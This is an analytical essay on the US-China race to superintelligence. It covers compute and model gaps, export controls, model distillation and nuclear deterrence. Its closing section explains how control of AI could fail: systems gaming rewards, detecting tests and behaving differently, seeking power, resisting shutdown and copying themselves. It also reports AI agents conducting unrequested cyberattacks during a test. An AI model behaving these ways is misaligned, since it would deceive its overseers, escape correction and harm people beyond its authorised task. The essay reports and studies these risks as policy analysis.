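# The race to superintelligence, national self-interest and collaboration with China on AI risk

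## Terms of the debate and where the two countries stand

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and American politicians, company heads and researchers disagree about how hard the United States should try to stay ahead. They disagree most sharply about superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. The practical question is whether a government that cares only about its own country should try to reach superintelligence first, however fast it has to move.

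Many in Washington think the United States should race to develop advanced AI first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how the idea of a race took hold there. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. President Donald Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and his colleagues oppose racing. They want the United States to work on safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking China into a race it does not yet seem determined to run. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, go further and argue that even a moratorium, an agreed halt to the development of superintelligence, can be in each state's own interest. Both camps appeal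 to the national interest, and much depends on what they mean by it and by a few other terms.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. It is a lower bar than superintelligence, and it was the subject of the commission's recommendation. The two are often discussed together because AGI may quickly lead to superintelligence. An AI that can do AI research could help build a better AI, which would be better still at building the next. This feedback loop is known as an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that sceptics doubt the effects would spread so fast, since even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are also uncertain. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts put the chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by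 2047 at 50%, but the predicted dates have since moved much earlier, and a few researchers think AGI is already here.

There is no agreed definition of superintelligence, as Roussel and colleagues concede. They define it as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all economically relevant domains". This is good enough for an argument about incentives, but it would work less well in a treaty, because two governments could disagree in good faith about whether a particular system met the definition.

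Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. An AI that obeys a hostile government is a different danger, though both are called AI risks. Compute means the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. A lead is how far one country's AI is ahead of another's. It can be measured in at least three ways, by months, computing power or measured capability, and the results can differ widely for the same two countries.

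The last term, "race", causes the most trouble. In the strict sense, a race is development in which each state puts being first to superintelligence above safety. Ordinary technological competition doesn't require this. China can try to sell the cheapest models or install the most industrial robots, and the United States can try to sell the best chips, without either aiming at superintelligence or cutting any safety tests. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a survey of public reporting from October, reports that China has more robot installations, AI publications and AI patents than the United States, and that Chinese models often top the usage rankings on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models. These leads are not evidence that China is racing towards superintelligence, and an American can want to win those markets without favouring such a race.

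A middle position is to keep a lead over China and use some of it to proceed more cautiously. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay on how industry and government could pace frontier development, which means deliberately slowing it, without stopping, so that safety work can keep up. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* treats that proposal as a baseline for cooperation with China. Someone who holds this view can support export controls on chips to preserve the lead and still think a headlong race is foolish.

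The research literature does not always account for a country that moves slowly while staying ahead. In the model that Roussel and colleagues build, a state can either pause or "race", which they define as continuing with standard safety precautions. They limited the model to two choices because, they argue, governments face yes-or-no decisions. But both a careful front-runner and a reckless one then count as racing, so a finding that "racing" is irrational in this sense does not automatically show that moving slowly while staying ahead is irrational.

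### "Super intelligence" in official texts

Since September 2026 the American government has used "superintelligence", the researchers' term, for AI in general. Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 22 that the United States should drop the term "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out that the president was rebranding AI with an existing term of art.

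Trump's order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that this law covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. That includes spam filters and software that recommends films. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a new statutory definition, so the meaning may change. Trump wants companies to use the term too, and said in November that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make it mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding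 rule would probably need a formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge.

A proposal in Congress uses the word in its older sense. On September 23, the day after the UN speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes superintelligence as one type of AI. Under the White House's usage, a ban on super intelligence would outlaw the entire AI industry.

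The confusion also affects diplomacy. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name. China's foreign ministry was more guarded, saying that it "respects the US side's wording", Mint reported, and it continued to call the technology artificial intelligence. During the visit, the two governments agreed to open a dialogue on AI risks and benefits. If an American account of such talks refers to the risks of super intelligence, it may mean fraud, cyberattacks or faulty software, so a reader cannot infer that anyone discussed machines that outthink people. Researchers write the term as one word and the White House writes it as two, but the two spellings sound the same.

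### What counts as the national interest

Roussel and colleagues assume that states care mainly about survival, prosperity and position in the international system. Participants in the American debate usually also name security from attack and political independence, meaning that no foreign power can dictate how the country governs itself. A policy is in the national interest if it serves these goals better than the alternatives.

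This standard deliberately gives no weight to deaths abroad, except where they come back to harm a country's own citizens. Under it, the American government would count human extinction as the loss of some 340 million Americans, not of eight billion people. That is still a total loss from Washington's point of view, so an argument from self-interest can reach the same conclusion as an argument from the interest of humanity. The two can diverge when a policy offers a good chance of American dominance and a small chance of catastrophe everywhere. Someone who weighs all people equally will see the dominance largely as a transfer from other countries and will find the risk hard to justify, while a purely self-interested American government would count the dominance as a gain and might accept the risk.

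How readily it would do so depends on which of its interests it ranks highest. The United States and China can both survive and grow richer, but only one country can be first. A government that cares mostly about being first will therefore accept more danger to win than one that cares mostly about its people's safety and income, even if the two agree on every fact about AI.

The national interest is also distinct from that of the companies building AI. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressing the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". He may be right, but the policy would benefit Meta whether or not it benefited the country, because a firm collects much of the reward for speed while the public bears much of the risk.

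The argument is limited to national self-interest because of doubts that a halt to superintelligence development is feasible. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be safe. Polling found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop it before then. Critics mostly replied that a halt might be desirable but would never hold, because each state would gain by defecting. Appeals to the good of humanity do not answer that objection, but an argument that racing harms the country doing it would, at least in part. Roussel and colleagues note that, on the critics' own reasoning, self-interest is necessary for a moratorium to be feasible but may not be sufficient, since states might want a halt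 and still have no way to check that the other side was complying.

### The gap between models

American companies have the most capable models, and Chinese companies are months rather than years behind. The most specific recent estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which put the gap at about 6.5 months in October 2026, as ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reported. In the same analysis, the institute estimates that the United States has roughly sixteen times as much training compute as China. According to Heffernan, the institute thinks this advantage alone would put the United States about 13 months ahead, but that Chinese labs make up around half of that lead by training on the outputs of American models, an accusation that Beijing rejects. Because the 6.5-month estimate is tied to this disputed explanation, it deserves a wide margin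 of error.

Other measures make the gap look smaller or larger. On Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which is which, the top American model in March 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 1,503 points, and the top Chinese model was Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, with 1,464. Stanford's AI Index reports this as a gap of 2.7%, but the percentage means little because the points don't measure a quantity. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point difference means that people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Both countries have released stronger models since. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and the American and British governments tested it and found it significantly below the newest American models in cyber capabilities.

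These results are consistent with each other if everyday questions have become too easy to separate the best models, so that the American lead shows mainly on hard tasks. Hard tasks matter more for an argument about superintelligence. Public comparisons also leave out anything the laboratories have built but not released, so the actual gap could be wider or narrower.

### The gap in compute

The most widely circulated estimate is that the United States has 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China has 15%. The Korea Times repeated it in September 2026 without a source. It comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025), by researchers at Georgetown University, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. The percentages are shares of the total performance of the supercomputers in the paper's dataset, not of all the AI chips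 in the world.

Epoch AI has since counted chips by owner. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The American total must be higher, since those five do not include firms such as SpaceXAI. Google alone owned about a quarter, the equivalent of some five million of Nvidia's H100 chips, in the estimate of Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. (The H100 serves as the common unit. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains the conversion: divide a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100.)

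Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same database to calculate China's share at about 11%. That is a share of electrical power, and China's share of actual computation is probably smaller because Chinese chips do less work per watt. But the database is incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips sold to companies based in China and omits smuggled ones. Ownership also doesn't show who is using a chip, since a Chinese company can rent American hardware in a third country. The Institute for Progress tried to include smuggled and rented chips, and estimated 4.6 million H100-equivalents for China in October 2026, about a million of them through foreign cloud services. It expects 8.8 million in 2027. The 4.6 million would be almost a quarter of the roughly 20 million worldwide that Epoch AI's Google figure implies for late 2025, but the world total has grown since then, so the true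 share must be lower. A fair reading of these sources puts China's share somewhere between a tenth and a fifth.

In November 2026 Epoch AI published an analysis comparing Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, with Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which SpaceXAI owns and Anthropic also uses. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Colossus 2*, and the ratios are calculated from them.

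| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 13.7 |
| Power for computing | 170 MW | 946 MW | 5.6 |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion | 5.6 |
| Next projected size (H100-equivalents) | 141,000 (early 2028) | 1,824,000 (early 2027) | 12.9 |

China's Horinger site has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2. The American site draws 5.6 times the power and gets about 2.5 times as much computation from each watt. China is short of chips rather than electricity, and Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports Epoch AI's judgement that the gap will not close this decade. Huawei's output this year will amount to less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, mainly because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of that memory in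 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

The estimate for Horinger rests on indirect evidence. Analysts measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much heat it could remove, and inferred the electrical load. They then estimated the chips from Huawei's sales and checked the result against the site's substation and backup generators. The work is careful, but the error could be sizeable. Comparing two buildings also doesn't show how much computing power each country has, because Huawei's campus at Wuhu may reach 151,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and Chinese companies can spread their work over many sites and rent capacity abroad.

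The United States is far ahead of China in compute but only modestly ahead in models. For anyone who wants to keep the lead while moving carefully, the model lead in months is the more useful figure, because it gives a rough limit on how long American laboratories could pause alone before Chinese laboratories caught up. At present speeds, that is about half a year. It might be somewhat longer in practice, because a pause would also slow Chinese laboratories to the extent that they advance by learning from American models.

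## The argument for racing and the value of winning

A lead of about half a year matters enormously if the first country to build superintelligence can dominate all the others. It matters much less if coming second only means a smaller share of the profits. Supporters of a race expect something close to domination. They rarely set out their whole argument in one place, and few of them hold every part of it, but it needs five premises:

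1. The first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage, meaning that it could overpower every rival.
2. China will build superintelligence whatever the United States does.
3. The United States can keep its lead.
4. A lead buys time to make AI safe.
5. A Chinese victory would be intolerable.

The argument for racing assumes that China would not stop if the United States did, since otherwise the United States could end the race by stopping. It also assumes that the United States can keep its lead, since otherwise racing is futile. The premise that a lead buys time matters most to people who fear AI itself, because it gives them, too, a reason to want the United States to win.

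### Who holds the premises

The fullest statement comes from Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, in the long essay *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, opens by claiming that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that China could still win the race. Aschenbrenner holds all five premises. He thinks a comfortable lead makes caution possible, since a country that is only just ahead can't stop to fix problems. He favours racing even though he describes the control of AI much smarter than people as an unsolved problem and says that failure could easily be catastrophic. He has since founded an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University, which assigns the essay to its students.

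Official documents are less explicit. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's call for a new Manhattan Project makes sense only if being first is worth a huge effort and China is trying too. The original Manhattan Project began from fear of a German bomb, but Germany turned out to be nowhere near building one. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for American dominance in AI, but it describes the prize as the largest AI ecosystem, which would let the United States set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. A country could win that prize by selling chips and models widely, without reaching superintelligence first.

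In September 2026, after several heads of AI companies called for a slowdown, Republican leaders defended the race. Trump said the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way. He also suggested that winning would help with the risks, as Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted some guardrails but warned that rushed rules would make the country "lose the race to China", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese.

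El Destape's *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA* reports the argument behind Cruz's remark at more length. He said that China was going at full speed without safety limits and was about six months behind. If the government shut down the American industry, he argued, China would catch up in six months and then pull far ahead, leaving the United States with no tools to defend itself. In June he had given a different reason, reported in Townhall's *Ted Cruz* (2026). He said the winner's values "will suffuse AI", so a Chinese victory would spread surveillance, propaganda and social control.

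These two arguments concern different races. Values spread through the models people use, and Chinese models already top some usage rankings, though they aren't the most capable. An American who worries about Chinese values in AI should care about the price and availability of American models at least as much as about who builds superintelligence first.

### Amodei's case for slowing down from in front

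Dario Amodei accepts most of the premises, but he doesn't conclude that the United States should go as fast as it can. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), he writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Two things persuaded him that it makes sense now. From about the summer of 2026, AI has been doing more and more of the work of building its successors, which could outrun anyone's ability to understand and control it. He was also alarmed by what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

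Amodei's plan has three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

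In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that any slowdown in AI development should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian governments. He argues that if American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Those projects would then run the safety risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and if they avoided disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. He would withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, crack down on smuggling, stop Chinese companies from copying American models without permission, and tighten security at the laboratories.

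Two months later he developed the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. If he stopped believing this, he writes, Anthropic would stop. He proposes legislation with five elements: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. One speed limit would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. He still wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he backs three bills to tighten them.

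Two or three waits of that length would use up a six-month lead if China kept going at full speed. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. thezvi, who supports the export bills, complains that Amodei never says whether he would want a pause that China and everyone else joined. This matters because his objection would support a treaty if it applied only to stopping alone, but would count against one if it applied to any pause.

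Asking for China's cooperation is also in tension with trying to keep it as far behind as possible. China's foreign ministry dismissed the first essay as fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, said China would want the United States to drop export controls in exchange for cooperation. Amodei's defenders could reply that a rival with no hope of winning has more reason to accept limits. That may be true, but the United States can't keep the controls permanently and also offer to lift them in exchange for cooperation.

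Anthropic also has a commercial interest in some of this, because it sells access to the models that Chinese companies copy and loses customers to the cheaper copies. Shultz argues that copying is a business problem that Amodei presents as a threat to national security. It could be both, if the copies help China's most advanced laboratories keep up.

### What it would take to defeat a nuclear deterrent

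Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate a decisive advantage. An American-led coalition with far better technology routed a large Iraqi army in about a hundred hours of ground fighting. A few months' lead in AI would not normally produce that kind of superiority, but it could if superintelligence sped up all of science and engineering, so that the leader made decades of progress in weapons while its rival was still only a few months behind in software.

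But unlike Iraq, China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. A nuclear deterrent holds as long as an attacker expects retaliation it could not bear. To defeat one, a state with superintelligence would have to make retaliation practically impossible. It could try to destroy the weapons before launch, which would mean tracking submarines and mobile missile launchers and hitting nearly all of them at once. It could try to disable the command system so that the launch order never reached the crews. It would then have to shoot down any missiles that were still launched. AI could help with each of these tasks. For instance, better analysis of sensor data might make submarines easier to find, and automated factories might produce interceptors by the thousand.

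Writing for RAND, an American research organisation, in 2025, the political scientist James Fearon doubted that superintelligence could neutralise a rival's nuclear arsenal. One reason to agree with him is the number of warheads an attacker would have to stop. Public estimates put China's stockpile at about 600 in 2025. If an attacker had a 99% chance of stopping each warhead, independently of the others, six would get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be about one in 400. Even with a 99.9% chance per warhead, there would be about a 45% chance that at least one got through and could destroy a city.

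The real figures would differ. Not every warhead is on a missile ready to fire, and the chances are not independent, since one flaw in a command system might disable hundreds of weapons together. But an attacker relying on such a flaw would need to be sure it was still there, and could not rehearse the attack. As the other side saw the danger grow, it could also build more warheads, hide them better or add cruder ways of passing on orders, all of which cost much less than a system for disarming a nuclear power.

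The same arithmetic suggests that a superintelligence powerful enough to give the United States a decisive advantage over China, as Americans hope, might not be powerful enough to give China one over the United States, as they fear. The United States has roughly 1,700 deployed warheads, many of them on submarines. Even with a 99.9% chance of stopping each warhead, China would have less than one chance in five of stopping them all.

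A nuclear deterrent only protects against the gravest attacks, though. No president could credibly threaten nuclear war over a cyberattack on a bank, the loss of export markets or very persuasive propaganda. Amodei's drones could also win a conventional war far from either country's homeland. A rival with superintelligence might therefore do the United States great harm while avoiding anything that would provoke a nuclear strike. This is the better argument for a large winner's advantage, but that advantage would be less than decisive, because the United States could lose influence and income this way and still survive and govern itself.

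How much danger a country should accept to win depends heavily on that difference. Suppose, for illustration, that racing raised America's chance of arriving first by 30 percentage points and the chance of a national catastrophe by 5 points. Racing would be worthwhile only if coming second were more than a sixth as bad as the catastrophe. Conquest by a foreign power would easily be that bad, but falling behind as American carmakers have fallen behind China's in electric vehicles would not be nearly so bad.

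### Inventing a technology and using it

The economic case for a decisive advantage also has problems. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue in *Engines of Power* (2023) that general-purpose technologies such as electricity increase a country's military power gradually, as they spread through its industry and armed forces. Ding has made a similar argument about economic power. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers largely because it trained enough mechanical engineers to put new machinery to use across its economy. On this view, when a laboratory first builds superintelligence will matter less than how well a country uses AI over the following decades.

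Superintelligence may spread faster than earlier technologies. Electricity spread slowly partly because people had to redesign factories and learn new trades. A superintelligence could do much of the redesigning itself, and a company could run as many copies of it as its chips allowed. If so, history is a poor guide to how fast the benefits would spread through software, finance or research.

Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that a higher benchmark score doesn't produce drones. Somebody has to obtain the minerals, make the parts, build the factories and move the finished weapons to where the fighting is. China is strong in many of these areas. NDTV reports that American drones and precision-guided missiles need rare earths whose supply China can restrict, and that American data centres rely on Chinese components. Even if an American superintelligence designed a much better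 drone, the United States could still have to wait for the magnets needed to build it.

Bauschard also argues that leading in AI is too vague a goal. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China has AI in use in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. In a conflict, the important question would be whether one side had a specific advantage, such as a cyber weapon that the other could neither detect nor recover from, and whether that advantage lasted past the next model release. On the present evidence, such advantages look much more likely than general dominance. To achieve general dominance within a lead of six months, a country would need AI to speed up manufacturing and military deployment nearly as much as research. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but it is a much stronger assumption than the first premise states.

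Bauschard also says that Amodei fears AI might escape human control but assumes, when he turns to China, that it would obey Beijing. This charge is only partly fair, because Amodei considers both possibilities when he says that Chinese projects would first have to survive the safety risks. But the two possibilities call for different policies. A Chinese government that lost control of its AI would not have won anything, and the United States would have had good reason to help it avoid the accident.

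### Whether the lead can last

Export controls are the main tool for keeping the American lead, and China's shortage of chips suggests they work to some extent. The Trump administration has kept the controls on the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment while allowing some older chips through. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but no longer its best, to approved customers in China, with the American government taking a quarter of the proceeds. Beijing has mostly avoided buying the H200 so that it can develop China's own chip industry, according to NDTV. China's industrial policy therefore has some of the same effect as an American export ban, but Beijing could change it at any time.

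China has other ways to get American computing power. Smugglers move chips through Southeast Asia, and Chinese companies legally rent chips in data centres there. A bill in Congress would restrict the renting, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that enforcing it would mean monitoring data centres in several countries, including Japan. The administration has also been reluctant to punish Chinese companies severely, because Beijing could retaliate by cutting off rare earths. Chan expects any controls to work only by degrees.

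Limiting China's compute can be useful even if it only partly succeeds. The Institute for Progress estimates that sixteen times as much compute is worth about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so as a rough rule each doubling is worth a little over three months. If sales of H200s doubled the compute of China's leading laboratories, they would shorten the United States' lead by about three months. This assumes that progress depends smoothly on compute, which may stop being true if AI begins to do most of the research.

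China can also copy, for example through distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another to transfer some of its abilities cheaply. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* prefers the broader term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Besides distilling, a laboratory that stays a few months behind can use methods that others have already proved, hire away fewer experts to find them, and buy older training data at a discount. ChinaTalk, like the Institute for Progress, thinks the gap would be much wider without such copying. It estimates the present gap at about nine months, including models that American companies have not released.

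Anthropic said in February that Chinese companies had harvested some 16 million exchanges with its models to copy them, and in September it described a single Alibaba campaign that harvested 151 million. American companies have responded by hiding their models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious requests. Anthropic says early evidence shows that the data distillers collect has fallen by 90% to 99%. At OpenAI, testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now do so in less than 1%.

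These defences have gaps. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning also does little to protect its programming skills, because a customer who writes software with the model can see every edit it makes. A rival can train on those edits and check the results by running the code. Much of the copying has focused on programming, the skill that matters most for AI that builds better AI.

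Theft could wipe out the lead in a model overnight, because a finished model is a set of files that a spy could steal. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that the leading American laboratories treated security as an afterthought and were practically handing their secrets to the Chinese Communist Party. A thief would still need chips to run the stolen model at scale and to train its successor, so an advantage in compute would survive the theft.

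Some of what American laboratories gain by going faster soon reaches their Chinese competitors, which weakens the case for speed. Chip controls and better security add to the lead without requiring faster development. A government that cared only about staying ahead would put more effort into stopping these leaks and might not need to race at all.

### Whether anyone would spend the lead on safety

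Slowing down could shrink the American lead less than Cruz supposes, because Chinese laboratories learn so much from American models. ChinaTalk's article considers two policies milder than the shutdown he warns against. If the United States restricted its companies' compute, or their use of AI to automate research, it would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. By the rule of thumb above, halving their compute would set American laboratories back about three months. If companies waited longer to release finished models, the true gap might stay the same or even widen, since China would have less to copy.

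However, delaying releases is a weak form of caution. It gives companies time to test a model before criminals can get hold of it, but it does not protect against a dangerous model already running inside the laboratory. Restricting research addresses that danger more directly but gives up more of the lead.

Representative Greg Casar draws a stronger conclusion from the copying. In MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, he argues that a pause on the most advanced American models would also slow China down, and he wants to combine it with a treaty. He is right that a pause would slow China, but China would still make progress with its own researchers and millions of chips, and it would eventually catch up during a long pause.

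That is also a problem for Amodei, who wants an extra year or two when the lead is probably between six and nine months. Because Chinese laboratories would slow down somewhat as well, the United States might gain more time than its current lead, perhaps close to a year if it also stopped most of the copying. Gaining two years would almost certainly require China's agreement. The lead is long enough to start the safety work he describes but unlikely to be long enough to finish it.

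It is doubtful that a government would spend even that much. The United States has a lead now, and its president has refused to use it for this purpose. Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and said the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The nuclear precedent is mixed. The Manhattan Project did not slow down when Germany surrendered in May 1945. In the four years when only the United States had the bomb, it offered to put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms, and American factories kept making bombs throughout the negotiations.

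The premises of the argument for racing help explain why governments are reluctant to use a lead for safety. If the first superintelligence determines who rules the world, every month of caution risks everything, and a government that isn't sure whether it is six months ahead or nine will want to keep its whole lead. The more firmly leaders believe in a decisive advantage, the less likely they are to use their lead for safety. Leaders who expect a modest advantage can be more careful, but they also have less reason to race.

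Some supporters of racing reply that there is little to be careful about. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, considers the risks overblown, and Trump has said that robots will not take over the world. If they are right, using a lead for safety would be a waste, but the time a lead gives for safety would also be no reason to race. Trump has also said that the government would sound the alarm if a danger appeared and would always have some way to stop the machines, though he did not specify one.

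David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, says that if the companies' unreleased models frighten them, they can slow down without anyone's permission. He says they already have a selfish reason to be careful, because they could face enormous lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack. He suspects that they want rules that would hold back newer competitors. The threat of lawsuits is real, and big companies could write the rules in their own favour. Sacks's argument works for harms that a company could pay for and survive. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and a company that slowed down alone would lose business to its American rivals.

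The strongest reply is that a lead is worth having even if the present government won't use the extra time for safety. A later president might, or the same one might after a serious accident, and a country that had already fallen behind would not have the choice. This is a good reason to keep chip controls and protect the laboratories, but a poor reason to cut safety tests in order to arrive sooner, since the lead is only useful if the country uses it before something goes badly wrong. Even *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press that calls for the free world to win the race to AGI, warns that existential risks would remain for whoever reached superintelligence.

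## Loss of control as a danger to the country that wins

A superintelligence that escaped human control would endanger the country that built it at least as much as that country's rivals. A government can therefore fear such a system out of self-interest alone. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, wrote in an editorial before Xi's visit to Washington that "no nation can survive an uncontrollable superintelligence." Winning the race does not protect a country from this danger and may leave it more exposed.

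China's nuclear weapons could deter an American president from using a superintelligence against China, but not a superintelligence that took no orders from the president and had no cities to lose. Such a system would also start out in American data centres and on American networks, perhaps with access to American weapons. It could do enormous damage to the United States even if superintelligence could never defeat a nuclear deterrent, because it would not need to find Chinese submarines to cause that damage.

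### How control could fail

Engineers train modern AI systems, partly by rewarding the behaviour they want, rather than writing out the systems' goals. Rendall and colleagues describe two weaknesses in this method. First, the reward is a stand-in for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Second, a system can behave well in training for reasons its developers don't know, and then behave quite differently in use. Tests cannot rule this out, because the most advanced models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behaviour.

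An AI system's goal could be dangerous without being hostile. More resources and influence would help a system reach almost any goal, and being shut down would usually stop it from doing so. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have an incentive to gather power and resist correction. By the time people tried to switch it off, it might already have copied itself onto other computers.

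The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, which alarmed Amodei, happened in July 2026 during a test in a supposedly isolated environment. Within a few weeks, Anthropic and Meta also acknowledged that their AI systems had carried out hacks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Developers evidently can't count on keeping even today's systems within the limits they set, though these systems fell far short of superintelligence and nobody can infer from them how a superintelligence would behave.

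### Turning the racer's assumptions against the race

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reason for racing to superintelligence is also a reason to think the race extremely dangerous. They take no position on how likely loss of control is. They grant that superintelligence will give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their own survival first. They then ask what else must be true if superintelligence does give that advantage.

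One country could overpower the others only if its AI capability jumped too fast for them to respond. If AI improved gradually, China could build its own systems and keep roughly level, or it could see the danger coming and interfere before the American project was complete. Katzke and Futerman think an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI, might produce such a jump.

A system able to overpower the armed forces of every great power could also overpower those of the country that built it. If that country lost control of the system, no army could regain it. A sudden jump in capability would also make losing control more likely. Developers can only test their methods of control on the systems they have, and a method that works on those may fail on one many times more capable. They would have very little time to notice the failure and find a better method, and a race would draw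 researchers away from the problem just when it was most urgent.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the probability of losing control would be high. Their argument doesn't support a conclusion this strong, which is also hard to reconcile with their refusal to estimate the likelihood. They give good reasons to think that a sudden jump is more dangerous than gradual progress, but the risk from a sudden jump could still be small.

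The point about severity is harder to answer, because much of the expected military advantage comes from letting AI act on its own, faster than people can. A government could instead have AI design weapons that only people command, and a careful one might manage to keep a rogue AI in a laboratory from controlling them. Reserving more decisions for people would make the government safer from its own AI, but less likely to gain the overwhelming superiority that justified the race.

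The critique doesn't apply to an official who only wants American models to outsell Chinese ones. It also doesn't prove that a frightened government would stop. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If Washington regards a Chinese victory as no better than losing control, it will go ahead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, also warn that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk rather than fall behind. But Katzke and Futerman's example treats China's behaviour as fixed, and Washington could decide differently if the two countries could reach an agreement.

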